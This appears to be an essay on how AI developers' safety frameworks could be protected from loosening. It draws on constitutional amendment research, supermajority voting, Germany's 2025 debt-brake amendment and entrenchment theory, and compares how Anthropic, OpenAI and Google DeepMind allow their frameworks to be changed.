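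The first of their three analyses compared 57 democracies. Countries with stricter amendment rules tended to have fewer amendments, while those with more civic activism or political trust tended to have more. Group membership made no clear difference. The researchers accepted a result if there was at least a 90% probability that the effect was in the direction they reported, which is a fairly lenient standard.

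Blake and colleagues then followed 80 democracies over time and compared each country with itself, which removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as their legal traditions. When civil society became more active, amendments became more likely in every country except South Korea and Denmark. They also found no sign that amendments led to more social capital later on. This makes it more believable that an active civil society leads to amendments, although a third factor, such as a popular reform movement, could still raise both.

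The same analysis is less informative about the effect of the rules themselves. Strictness changed over time in only 16 countries, and it had the expected effect in all of them. But the measure of strictness includes the balance of parties in the legislature, and the researchers interpret the result as an effect of growing divisions between chambers. The result is therefore evidence that amendments become rarer when veto players disagree more, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a country rewrote its amendment rule and kept the same politicians.

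The last analysis covered constitutional amendments in American states from 1987 to 2009, and treated proposal by the legislature separately from ratification by voters. Whether a legislature needed two thirds or a simple majority made no credible difference to how many amendments it proposed. Referendum rules did affect how many amendments voters ratified. State constitutions are easy to amend by international standards, so a two-thirds rule may matter more elsewhere. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to protect a text only by requiring a larger majority in the proposing body.

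All these studies count amendments, and sometimes grade their importance, but they do not record whether an amendment strengthened or weakened a protection. They therefore cannot show whether a strict amendment procedure would prevent the loosening of AI oversight thresholds. A procedure that halves the number of amendments could block corrections and loosening equally, or could block mostly corrections.

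### How long constitutions last

A text that is too hard to amend may not survive at all. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 new constitutions in independent states between 1789 and 2006, about three quarters of which had been replaced or suspended by 2006. Their average lifespan was 17 years overall, 32 in Western Europe and 12.4 in Latin America, and only 19% could be expected to last 50 years. The legal scholar Richard Albert, interviewed by Leviton in *made to be broken*, puts the average for democracies at 43 years.

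The researchers then asked which constitutions lasted longest. They measured how easy each was to amend by estimating the chance of an amendment in a given year under its procedure, with all other factors held at their averages. Constitutions one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for those one standard deviation harder.

Their explanation starts with a president who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The president will amend the constitution if that is easy, but if it is difficult, may either give up or replace the whole constitution. Getúlio Vargas of Brazil could not stand for re-election under the 1934 constitution, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments through hostile legislatures, and replaced their constitutions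 in 1993 and 1999.

In Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, by contrast, presidents in the 1990s and 2000s relaxed their term limits by amendment. Elkins and colleagues correctly count these constitutions as survivors, but the term limits did not survive intact. A safety framework's survival is worth little if the developer has amended away its thresholds, so the 70% figure is not a reason to make loosening easy. Elkins and colleagues give Mexico as an example of a limit that held, since no president has managed to overturn the one-term rule in its 1917 constitution. They credit the constitution's legitimacy, because people who respect a text are more likely to resist together when a leader violates it.

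*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that greater flexibility mostly reduced the risk that a constitution would be replaced, but that the risk rose again when flexibility was very high. One possible explanation is that politicians have little reason to defend a constitution that is so easy to change that they can't rely on it.

Tsebelis doubts this second half of the finding. The risk starts to rise in the middle of the range, which hardly counts as extreme flexibility. The book also treats frequent amendment as a sign of flexibility, so a troubled country that keeps amending its constitution and then abandons it makes lenient rules look dangerous. And it includes dictatorships, where the constitution may have little to do with events. Among the democracies in his own data, Tsebelis finds nine constitutions more than a century old that are clearly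 strict or lenient. Three are strict (those of the United States, Canada and Austria) and six are lenient, including those of Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. That slightly favours flexibility, but nine surviving constitutions are weak evidence without a comparison with those that failed.

Norway is the favourite example of a flexible constitution. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted a hundred years, and Ginsburg and Melton attribute the two centuries of Norway's mainly to how easy it is to change. Its amendment rule does not look easy, however, because a proposal must wait until after the next election and then win a two-thirds vote in parliament. Norwegians have still amended the text hundreds of times because their parties are used to agreeing on such changes, so the flexibility comes mostly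 from practice rather than from the rule.

Contiades and Fotiadou report that Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin, who write about empirical legal research, criticized the endurance research for turning abstract ideas, such as how specific a constitution is, into something countable. Contiades and Fotiadou add that a constitution can last a long time without being a good one. Elkins and colleagues themselves warned in 2007 that they had filled gaps in the data with averages, which makes weak results look more certain than they are.

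A more serious problem is that the 2007 estimate of how easy a constitution is to amend depends on formal rules measurably affecting amendments. By 2014, Ginsburg and Melton could find no such effect once they included the previous constitution's amendment rate, and they acknowledged flaws in their own earlier measure. If the later result is right, the gap between 70% and 13% rests on a very noisy score. If Tsebelis is right that rules do matter, the 2007 result is easier to believe, but its exact figures are not. The safest reading is that very strict rules carry a real risk of people discarding the text, and that nobody knows what level of difficulty is best.

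### What a small organisation can take from this

None of these scholars studied companies, so anyone writing an amendment rule for a safety framework has to judge which of their mechanisms would also work in a company.

Tsebelis's point that lenient rules permit change without causing it is the most likely to apply to AI oversight, because it depends only on people needing each other's agreement. If a board can loosen a threshold by simple majority and has never done so, that reflects well on its current members, but it is not evidence that the threshold would hold with other members, or with the same ones in a year when the company is losing money. A strict rule narrows the range of outcomes, which is valuable when nobody knows who will be in charge.

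As with second legislative chambers, adding a veto player makes amendment harder only if its members are likely to disagree with the first one. If a company fills a new safety committee with executives who already sit on the board, the committee's vote adds little. A body that cannot block an amendment does not count at all, so by this measure Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board only has to consult, currently adds nothing to the formal difficulty of amending the company's policy.

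On Tsebelis's index, raising a board's requirement from a simple majority to two thirds adds 0.17, while also requiring a simple majority in a separate body adds as much as 0.50. These weights come from the way Tsebelis built the index, and nobody has tested them separately, so they don't establish that a second body is three times as effective. But the result from the American states points in the same direction. Requiring a larger majority of legislators did not reduce proposals there, but the terms on which somebody else had to approve them made a difference.

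A company is more likely than a country to discard a strict text. Vargas needed the army's support to abolish a constitution, while a board could withdraw a voluntary policy at an ordinary meeting. Elkins and colleagues call a change an amendment if it follows the existing procedure, however large it is. By that definition, Anthropic's complete rewrite of February 2026 was an amendment, and it needed no more approval than the change to a footnote in May 2025. A company that makes its thresholds hard to amend should therefore apply at least the same procedure to replacing, suspending or withdrawing the whole policy, because otherwise the strict rule encourages larger changes. A board could also leave the text unchanged and interpret it loosely, much as judges adapt constitutions that are hard to amend.

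Other findings depend on voters and political parties. Trust and civic activism help reformers organise millions of people, but nine directors who already meet every month don't need that help. Requiring an election between two votes on an amendment gives the public a chance to remove the politicians who proposed it, but a company that copied this rule would get only a delay. Even in Greece, according to Contiades and Fotiadou, the election does not work as its designers intended, because people vote on other issues. The figures do not transfer either, so there is no reason to expect a safety framework to last 17 years, or a second approver to reduce amendments by the amount that Tsebelis's regression predicts.

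A company that polices itself also differs in enforcement from the countries Tsebelis studied. In this one respect, it resembles the dictatorships he left out. His results are therefore evidence that amendment rules matter *when people have to follow them*, but they give little support to a strict rule that nobody outside the company can enforce.

Habits may matter as much as the written rule. Contiades and Fotiadou cite the United Kingdom, which has no entrenched constitution, so a simple majority in Parliament can change almost anything. British politicians have still usually shown restraint, because they expect it of themselves and each other. A company without an outside enforcer relies on the same kind of expectation.

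Habits also form faster in a small group. A country's attitude to its constitution reflects generations of experience, but a board might have only three or four serious disputes over a threshold in its first years. If it relaxes the rule every time a release is at stake, later directors will see this as the normal way to handle a conflict, whereas delaying a release would give them a precedent to point to. Habits in a small group are also fragile, since a new chief executive and a few new directors could end them within a year. British politicians expect to be in opposition some day and to need the protections themselves, which also gives them a selfish reason for restraint that company executives seldom have.

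So a designer should still adopt a strict rule, but can write it to encourage good habits and let outsiders see whether they have formed. Anthropic's change log lists the versions that the company adopted, so readers cannot tell whether the board has ever rejected a proposal to loosen the policy. Requiring the company to publish rejected proposals, after a delay if necessary, would show whether approval is more than a formality. Directors who rejected a proposal could also cite the published record when the same proposal comes back.

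## Supermajorities: what a higher vote requirement does

A board will reject more proposals to loosen a threshold if each one needs more votes to pass. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority, such as two thirds of the votes, and is probably the best-known way to protect a text from being changed by the people who apply it. How much protection it gives on a company board depends on the number of directors and whether they have different reasons for their votes.

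### The case for requiring more votes

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic argument in 1962, in a chapter republished by Econlib as *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine somebody choosing a group's voting rule without knowing who will win the later votes. Other members may make decisions that harm him, but this expected harm falls as more members have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because he can veto anything that hurts him. Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, which rise steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs five votes out of nine and one member demands too much for his support, its backers can turn to somebody else. If it needs all nine, every member can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort of reaching agreement.

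Buchanan and Tullock expect people to want near-unanimity for decisions that could do severe damage. Their example is a zoning board that may need nearly all the neighbours to consent before it changes a plot's permitted use. By the same reasoning, loosening a threshold that guards against thousands of deaths should take more votes than approving a budget.

The argument has a gap when applied to AI companies, because unanimity removes the expected harm only for people who have a vote. A board could vote unanimously to impose a risk on the public. A supermajority requirement protects outsiders only if the directors who care about outsiders' safety have enough votes to block a change. On a board of seven, blocking a change takes three directors if it needs five votes to pass, and two if it needs six.

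A separate argument is that requiring broad agreement filters out short-lived pressure. Garoupa and Botelho (2021) write in *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* that amendment rules protect a constitution from "the caprices of occasional majorities". The argument assumes that temporary pressure affects some voters more than others, so that it produces a narrow majority but not a broad one, and that good evidence persuades nearly everybody.

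Both premises can fail on a board. A rival's product launch can worry every director in the same week, and good evidence about a model's risks may be too technical to persuade most of them. A supermajority rule also counts only how many people agree on one day, not how long they have agreed. Delay deals with short-lived pressure more directly. *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon, 2011) cites the political theorist Jon Elster's point that a harder amendment procedure can help by giving passions time to cool.

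### The case against

In *Counting the Many*, the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajorities are a poor remedy for the faults of majority rule. Some early users, such as the medieval church when electing popes, adopted them because they could not rely on unanimous agreement. Modern constitution writers instead use them to make decisions harder to reach, hoping for stability, consensus and protection for minorities.

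Schwartzberg objects that the supermajority is a "blunt instrument" because it protects existing institutions whether or not they deserve it, and gives a veto to the minority that prefers them. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system designed by a citizens' assembly, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. In the US Senate, opponents of civil rights laws used the filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote, to keep an unjust status quo in place.

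The law professor Adrian Vermeule supports much of this in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*. He cites May's theorem, a mathematical result from 1952, which shows that simple majority rule is the only fair way to choose between two options if fairness means treating all voters equally and both options equally. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies that a supermajority rule still treats all voters equally. It fails only to treat both options equally, and its purpose is to favour one of them.

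Schwartzberg's deeper objection is that a minority veto does not give citizens' judgements equal respect. This matters less on a board, because directors are there to do a job, but her point about the status quo still applies in full. If every change needs five votes out of seven, three directors can stop the board from tightening a threshold that is too lax. Requiring the same supermajority for tightening and loosening is therefore a mistake.

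She also accepts that a bias can be justified when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, as in jury trials, where many legal systems make it harder to convict than to acquit. Wrongly loosening a threshold for catastrophic harm looks like a similar case, so her argument allows a supermajority requirement for loosening those thresholds, but not one that covers the whole policy.

For constitutions, Schwartzberg prefers a slower process, such as two majority votes separated by a period of time, to a higher vote requirement. The law professor Eric Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, objects that a slower process also favours the status quo. He is right, but the two methods fail in different circumstances, as a small example shows.

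### A board of seven

Suppose a board of seven votes on a loosening with little evidence behind it, and each director independently favours it with probability 0.6. The chance of exactly *k* votes in favour is C(7, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(7−*k*), where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* directors out of seven. Summing these chances over every sufficient number of votes, the loosening has a 71% chance of passing if it needs four votes, 42% if it needs five and 16% if it needs six.

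Now suppose another proposal is a real correction, with evidence good enough that each director favours it with probability 0.9. It almost always passes if four votes are required, 97% of the time if five are, and 85% of the time if six are. Raising the requirement from four votes to five therefore blocks many bad proposals and few good ones. Defenders of supermajorities have this effect in mind, and it occurs here because directors can tell the two proposals apart. If they favoured both with probability 0.6, the higher requirement would block corrections as often as erosion.

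These figures also illustrate Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off. If good and bad proposals are equally common and passing a bad one does as much harm as blocking a good one, six votes is the best requirement. If blocking a good proposal is five times as harmful as passing a bad one, five votes is better. If passing a bad one is ten times as harmful as blocking a good one, even unanimity is better than six votes, although this ignores the bargaining problem with hold-outs.

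The least realistic assumption is that directors vote independently. They read the same management papers, and many own shares in the company. If all seven have the same incentive and always vote alike, the bad loosening passes 60% of the time under every rule, including unanimity. In a less extreme case, four directors vote as a bloc, perhaps because they are executives or represent large investors, and the other three vote independently.

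| Votes needed | Weak case, independent votes | Weak case, bloc of four | Weak case, all vote alike | Strong case, independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 71% | 60% | 60% | Over 99% |
| 5 of 7 | 42% | 56% | 60% | 97% |
| 6 of 7 | 16% | 39% | 60% | 85% |

If four of seven directors vote as a bloc, raising the requirement from four votes to five achieves very little, because the bloc needs only one of the other three. Political parties have the same effect in parliaments. Dixon points out that South Africa and the United States both require two thirds of the legislature for a constitutional amendment. The African National Congress could reach that share with almost no help from other parties, so the requirement worked much like a simple majority. In the United States, it has meant that both parties must agree.

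Requiring a second vote after a delay can help where a supermajority does not. If all seven directors vote alike because of a temporary pressure that is present 60% of the time, and the pressure at the second vote is unrelated to the pressure at the first, a proposal passes two simple-majority votes only 36% of the time. When the directors are independent, two such votes let the weak proposal through 50% of the time, which is slightly worse than a single five-vote requirement. Delay does not help against permanent pressure, such as a constant need to raise money. A board that faces both kinds of pressure has reason to use both methods.

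Management can also get round a supermajority by proposing the same loosening repeatedly, because it needs to win only once. A loosening with a 42% chance of passing has an 89% chance of passing at least once in four independent attempts (1 − 0.58^4 ≈ 0.89). In practice the attempts aren't independent, since a board that has just said no will probably say no again next month. But management can choose when to try again, such as after a bad quarter or the departure of a sceptic.

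Limiting a proposal to one attempt a year would slow this down but still allow four attempts in four years. A better rule would let a rejected loosening return only with evidence about risk or measurement that is new to the board. Most real corrections could meet that condition, but a proposal could not return just because it had become more profitable. The board could also require six votes for any proposal that has already failed. In the example, this would reduce the chance of success over four attempts from 89% to 65%.

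### Why two thirds means less on a small board

The two-thirds requirement used in constitutions gives weaker protection when a company copies it for a small group. If each voter independently favours a loosening with probability 0.6, the loosening passes about 65% of the time among three voters, 48% among nine and 11% among ninety-nine. Two votes in favour out of three is an ordinary result, but the share in favour among ninety-nine voters is seldom far from 60%, so it rarely reaches two thirds.

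A supermajority is harder to reach when there are more voters, which Dixon and Holden (2011) call the denominator problem in *Constitutional Amendment Rules*. If each voter decides by tossing a coin, a two-thirds majority occurs 50% of the time with three voters, 19% with twelve and less than 1% with a hundred. They also studied amendments in 41 American states and found that a lower house one standard deviation larger was associated with 14.6% fewer amendments. The sizes of these houses hardly changed during the period, so the result comes mostly from comparing different states, and other differences between the states could explain part of it.

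A larger body is more likely to block a proposal when support is below the required share, and more likely to pass it when support is above that share. For example, if each voter favours a proposal with probability 0.8, it will meet a two-thirds requirement about 90% of the time with three voters and over 99% of the time with ninety-nine. The result on a small board depends more on who happens to be a member.

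An earlier model in *Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden, 2009) gives an idea of how much the required fraction should change with the number of voters. Voters in the model weigh the risk that a few people block a useful change against the risk that a majority does them serious harm. The best requirement falls as the number of voters grows and rises with the importance of the issue. If the original American requirements were right in 1789, the model's equivalent for 2008 would be 53% of the House of Representatives and 59% of the Senate, down from two thirds of each, and 62% of the states, down from three quarters. The exact figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but the direction is plausible.

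A small board should therefore require a larger fraction than a parliament does. A board of seven would have to require six votes, or 86% of its members, to come near the 11% that a two-thirds rule gives with ninety-nine voters. But any two directors could then block a loosening, including a justified one.

Rounding also matters on small boards. Two thirds of seven rounds up to five votes, but two thirds of six is exactly four. If one of seven directors resigns and the company leaves the seat empty, the chance that the weak loosening passes rises from 42% to 54%. If the policy requires two thirds of the directors *present*, and four of the seven attend, three votes are enough. Germany avoids this by counting all members, present or not.

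A company can get around a two-thirds requirement by enlarging the board. Suppose four directors want a loosening and three oppose it, leaving it one vote short of two thirds. If the company appoints three more supporters, the vote becomes seven to three, which is enough. Drafters can prevent this by fixing the number of directors who can block a loosening, for example by providing that it fails if two or more do not vote for it. New appointees then cannot outvote the objectors, although the loosening could still pass if the objectors were removed. Neither a fraction nor a fixed number helps if a simple majority can repeal the voting requirement.

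### Germany's borrowing limit

Germany's "debt brake" is a real test of protecting a numerical threshold with a two-thirds requirement. Added to the constitution in 2009, it limits the federal government's structural borrowing to 0.35% of GDP. Garoupa and Botelho place Germany's amendment procedure among the most demanding of the 37 countries they compared, most of them in Europe. Both the Bundestag, which voters elect, and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, must approve an amendment.

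In March 2025, Germany loosened the limit within three weeks. The conservative CDU/CSU, led by Friedrich Merz, had won the election of 23 February after rejecting calls for more borrowing. On 4 March, it agreed on an amendment with the centre-left SPD, its likely coalition partner, according to Noerr's *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag*. The two parties needed the Greens' votes to reach two thirds in the outgoing Bundestag. In the new one, which was due to meet on 25 March, parties likely to oppose the plan held just over a third of the seats. The vote was therefore held in the old Bundestag, which was still legally in office.

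The Bundestag approved the amendment on 18 March by a final count of 512 to 206, with 489 votes needed, according to *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse*, a record of the vote on the website abgeordnetenwatch. Three days later, the Bundesrat approved it with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary (Rahn, 2025, *Germany*). The amendment kept the 0.35% figure in the constitution but exempted defence and related spending above 1% of GDP, with no upper limit, and a separate investment fund of €500 billion.

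Supporters argued that the danger had changed. Merz said that Germany had felt a "false sense of security" for at least a decade, and pointed to Russia and to an American government that seemed indifferent to Europe's fate. In the Bundestag's official transcript, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2025), the SPD's Johannes Fechner argued that the new parliament would need months before it could act, but would still make the spending decisions because the amendment only permitted borrowing. The Constitutional Court had refused to stop the vote. It rejected most of the challenges as clearly unfounded, but left open whether the rushed procedure had violated one member's rights.

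Johannes Vogel of the liberal FDP accused the conservatives of using an old majority to do the opposite of what they had told voters. He also complained that members had received changes to the bill on a Saturday and had to deal with them in committee the next day. Fechner replied that the original bill was only twelve pages long and members had had three days to read it. Vogel's colleague Frank Schäffler accepted that the vote might be legal, but said this parliament no longer had the political legitimacy to hold it.

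The Greens voted in favour, but DW's *Germany's Bundestag votes in favor of reforming 'debt brake'* (2025) quotes one of their leaders, Britta Haßelmann, telling the conservatives that conditions were "no different than they were in October 2024" and that everyone had known the country needed investment. Her criticism is stronger against the investment fund than against the defence exemption. Germany's railways had been in poor condition for years, whereas doubts about American protection had grown sharply within weeks. The defence exemption can therefore reasonably be seen as a correction. For the fund, the main change was that the conservatives were about to govern and would need the money.

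The two-thirds requirement had worked while the conservatives were in opposition, because nobody could reach two thirds without them. It stopped working when their interests changed. A company faces the same problem if the directors in its blocking minority are cautious in good years but would be less cautious if the company were short of cash.

The Greens, whose votes were decisive, opposed the plan at first. DW reports that they won a promise of €100 billion for climate investment in return for their support. Buchanan and Tullock predicted this kind of bargaining, and here the requirement for broader agreement added a condition to the loosening but didn't prevent it. On a board, a sceptical director might likewise accept a weaker threshold in exchange for a bigger research budget. That could be a good bargain for safety overall, but the board should disclose it in its published reasons,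 because otherwise the vote looks like agreement that the old threshold was wrong.

One case cannot show how well supermajority rules work in general, because people rarely propose changes they expect to be voted down. Schwartzberg told CMC Forum in 2023 that supermajority rules had probably kept all sorts of bad legislation from coming to a vote. Germany's supermajority requirement may have deterred several proposals for looser borrowing rules before 2025, including some sensible ones.

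The easiest weakness to fix is that whoever calls the vote can choose its date. A company could vote a week before a sceptical director joins, much as the German parties voted a week before the new parliament met. A fixed period of public notice makes this harder. The text of the German bill became available on 10 March, according to Omnilex (2025), so a 30-day notice period would have moved the vote to the new parliament. There, the far-right AfD, which wanted more defence spending but not the debt, and the Left, which opposed rearmament, could together have blocked the plan. Supporters would have called the delay dangerous, and a blocked plan would have illustrated Schwartzberg's objection to minority vetoes. A company that wants to loosen a safety threshold seldom has such a good reason to hurry, because waiting another month usually only delays a release.

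## Entrenchment: who can bind whom

A supermajority rule needs protection of its own, or a simple majority can repeal it. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than the same body's ordinary rules. How well it works depends mostly on whether removing the protection requires agreement from someone outside that body.

### Forms of entrenchment

The simplest form of entrenchment is one harder amendment procedure for the whole text. It is easy to apply, but it protects minor details, such as paragraph numbering, as firmly as fundamental rules, such as a ban on torture. Drafters can instead protect some provisions more strongly than others. In South Africa, two thirds of the National Assembly can amend most of the 1996 constitution, though some parts also need the support of six of the nine provinces. Changing section 1, which sets out the state's founding values, requires three quarters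 of the Assembly and six provinces.

Tiers suit a safety framework because most edits are harmless and a company should be able to make them quickly. Sorting edits into tiers is difficult, though. A rule that strongly protected the thresholds but not the footnotes would have allowed Anthropic's insider exclusion of May 2025. The tier should depend on how a change affects the developer's obligations, wherever it appears in the document, and someone other than the person proposing the change should judge that effect.

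An unamendable clause goes further and forbids certain changes altogether. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in lawmaking, or principles such as human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered that in March 1933 the Reichstag had given Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself, with the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment. The Constitutional Court can annul an amendment that violates Article 79(3). But Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution.

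Making a threshold unamendable would be a mistake because the first thresholds in this field were guesses. If its thresholds had been unamendable, Anthropic would still be treating early signs of autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, although it now thinks they do not call for them. An unamendable broad principle would stay suitable for longer, but it would be little more than a promise, because no court could annul a company's violation of its own policy.

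Rules can also survive without any special procedure. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) argues that politicians can protect a policy by strengthening the groups that will defend it or weakening those that would attack it. Congress could abolish Social Security, the American public pension, by an ordinary statute, but it doesn't because tens of millions of people receive the pension and most workers have paid into it.

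A developer could build similar support for a threshold, for example by letting large customers write it into their contracts. But practical entrenchment can also work against oversight. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. People still dispute what happened, and the employees had various motives, but the board had the legal power to dismiss him and could not make the decision last.

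### Ulysses and his crew

The usual argument for entrenchment is precommitment, which means restricting your own later choices because you expect to choose badly. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the story famous among political theorists and treated constitutions as one way for a society to bind itself.

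Stephen Holmes, another political theorist, added in 1988 that fixed rules can also let people do more. A parliament that had to agree on a voting procedure before every vote would have no time left to pass a budget. Similarly, a company with settled thresholds does not have to argue before each release about what counts as dangerous, and its engineers know in advance which safeguards they will need.

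Safety frameworks fit the story well, since their authors write them before the tempting releases arrive.

Elster later came to doubt the comparison with constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he argued that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their political opponents, and that a society that does want to bind itself may have no means of doing so. Ulysses could not untie himself, but a parliament or a board can usually loosen its own rules. It is bound only if a second party can refuse to let it do so.

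Ulysses needed the wax in his crew's ears as well as the ropes, because if the crew had heard the singing, they would have steered for the rocks with him still tied to the mast. A committee of executives who own shares would be a poor choice to constrain a board, because a profitable release tempts them as much as it tempts the directors.

The crew also untied Ulysses once they had passed the island. A company could likewise bind itself temporarily by promising not to loosen any threshold for a model between the start of its training and the decision about its release. It could still correct its thresholds between models, although a company that is always training a model would need to say which model each correction applied to.

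### The objection to binding successors

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation has the right to bind the next. He calculated that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that people would face uncertainty and conflict each time the laws were about to expire.

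The philosopher Jeremy Waldron put the objection differently in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Ulysses knows that the song will destroy his judgement, but a later majority that disagrees with a constitution's framers may be sane and may have thought about the question more carefully than they did. Anyone who calls the majority's view a temptation is assuming that the framers were right.

This argument from self-government has little force against binding a company's board, because directors have no democratic right to set the risks that other people face. Any democratic claim to set those risks would belong to the public. Directors, like a charity's trustees, accept the job under existing rules and can decline it if they dislike those rules.

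Waldron's point about knowledge is harder to answer. A board in 2028 will know far more about AI than the people who wrote its thresholds, and it may want to loosen one for that reason. This is a good argument against unamendable thresholds but a much weaker one against requiring a second party's agreement, because that party can consider new evidence and approve the change.

### A rule that governs its own change

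The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that an amendment rule could not logically be used to amend itself. His *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969) discusses section 88 of the Danish constitution, which requires an amendment to pass in parliament, pass again after an election, and then win a referendum in which the votes in favour make up at least 40% of the whole electorate.

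Suppose the Danes use this procedure to replace section 88 with an easier one. The new section gets its authority from the old section, which allows amendment only by the old procedure. But the new section allows amendment by a different procedure. The argument for obeying the new section therefore has a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises, so it is invalid.

Ross's solution was an unwritten rule above the constitution. Under it, people must obey the authority set up by section 88 until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had offered a simpler answer, which is to specify when each section applies. The old section governs changes until somebody replaces it, and the new one governs them afterwards, so the two never conflict.

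Danish voters had already used an amendment rule to relax that same rule, which is what Ross found puzzling. In 1939, a proposed constitution failed because only 44.5% of the electorate supported it, just short of the 45% required. In 1953, another won 45.8%, and it lowered the requirement to 40% for future amendments.

A company's amendment rule should work the same way, so that relaxing the rule takes at least as much agreement as the most protected change it covers. In South Africa's constitution, the clause that requires the support of three quarters of the Assembly to change the founding values requires the same support to change the clause itself. Germany's Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, but most German scholars conclude that the protection is implied. A company has no constitutional court to settle whether its amendment rule protects itself, so the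 drafters should state this in the rule.

### How 52 senators lowered a 60-vote requirement

Even a requirement that covers its own amendment can fail if the people it binds also decide what it means. US Senate rules required 60 votes to end debate on a nomination, and a larger majority, two thirds of the senators voting, to end debate on a change to the rules.

On 21 November 2013, the Senate Democratic leader, Harry Reid, claimed that a simple majority was enough to end debate on any nomination except one to the Supreme Court. The presiding officer ruled against him, as the text of the rule plainly required. Reid appealed to the full Senate, which decides such appeals by simple majority. It overturned the ruling by 52 votes to 48. In April 2017, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, took the same steps for Supreme Court nominations and won by the same margin. Neither vote changed the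 text of the rule.

The 60-vote requirement for ordinary bills had the same formal weakness, but McConnell left it alone in 2017. In April of that year, 61 senators from both parties signed a letter asking their leaders to keep it. Like British politicians, most of them could expect to need its protection one day, so this is the kind of practical entrenchment that Levinson and Sachs describe.

Anthropic's policy could be loosened in the same way. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps to propose amendments, also makes what Anthropic calls "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". A strict amendment rule would not stop that officer from deciding that the existing text already permits something. Whoever must agree to amendments therefore also needs the right to say that a new interpretation is in effect an amendment.

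### Who may change the frameworks

None of the three leading American developers requires the consent of an independent body before it changes its framework.

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who decides | Role of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
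| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Not specified | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal safety group recommends, and the board can reverse a decision |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Any of seven offices or groups | Not specified | Legal staff run the process, and two boards or their committees see material changes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Not specified | Not specified | None specified for changes |

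At OpenAI, the chief executive has the final say on the main framework unless the board steps in. The rewrite announced in August could change this. For its legal-compliance framework, OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. It does not promise to wait for their approval. The Foundation also has limited independence from the company, since almost all of its directors sat on the company's board after the 2025 restructuring.

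Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year and describes what it may update afterwards, without naming anyone who must approve the update. Google may well have a strict internal procedure, but employees who think a change went through improperly have no published procedure to compare it with.

Anthropic has the clearest rule of the three, but it lets only two people propose changes. Read literally, the rule means that a board that regretted approving a looser threshold would have to wait for those same two people to propose restoring the old one. In practice a determined board could instruct or replace them, but a clause allowing directors and trustees to propose changes would be much simpler.

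### From consultation to consent

Anthropic's trust is the body in the table that most resembles Ulysses's crew. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says they also choose their colleagues and successors by majority vote and only have to notify a board committee in advance.

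The board only has to consult the trustees on changes to the safety policy, though. Even if they all objected to a change, Anthropic could publish and apply it the same day.

Elsewhere in the same policy, Anthropic does require the trust's consent. The trust must approve outside reviewers, and it must join the board in approving a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers are creating anyway. Both powers are valuable, but they are weak because the board can delete either of them by amending the policy after consulting the trust. If the trustees were about to reject a Risk Report, the board could first remove their right to do so. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic has considered this, and the trustees could retaliate.

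Changing "in consultation with" to "with the consent of" would fix this, provided that any change to the new wording also required the trustees' consent. At present, the trustees have to talk the board out of a change, but with a right of consent they could withhold approval until they had seen enough evidence. Management would then have a reason to bring them the evidence early.

A consent requirement could go wrong if the trustees cannot judge the evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the four trustees in late October were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and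 a Harvard physicist. Two of them had joined since June.

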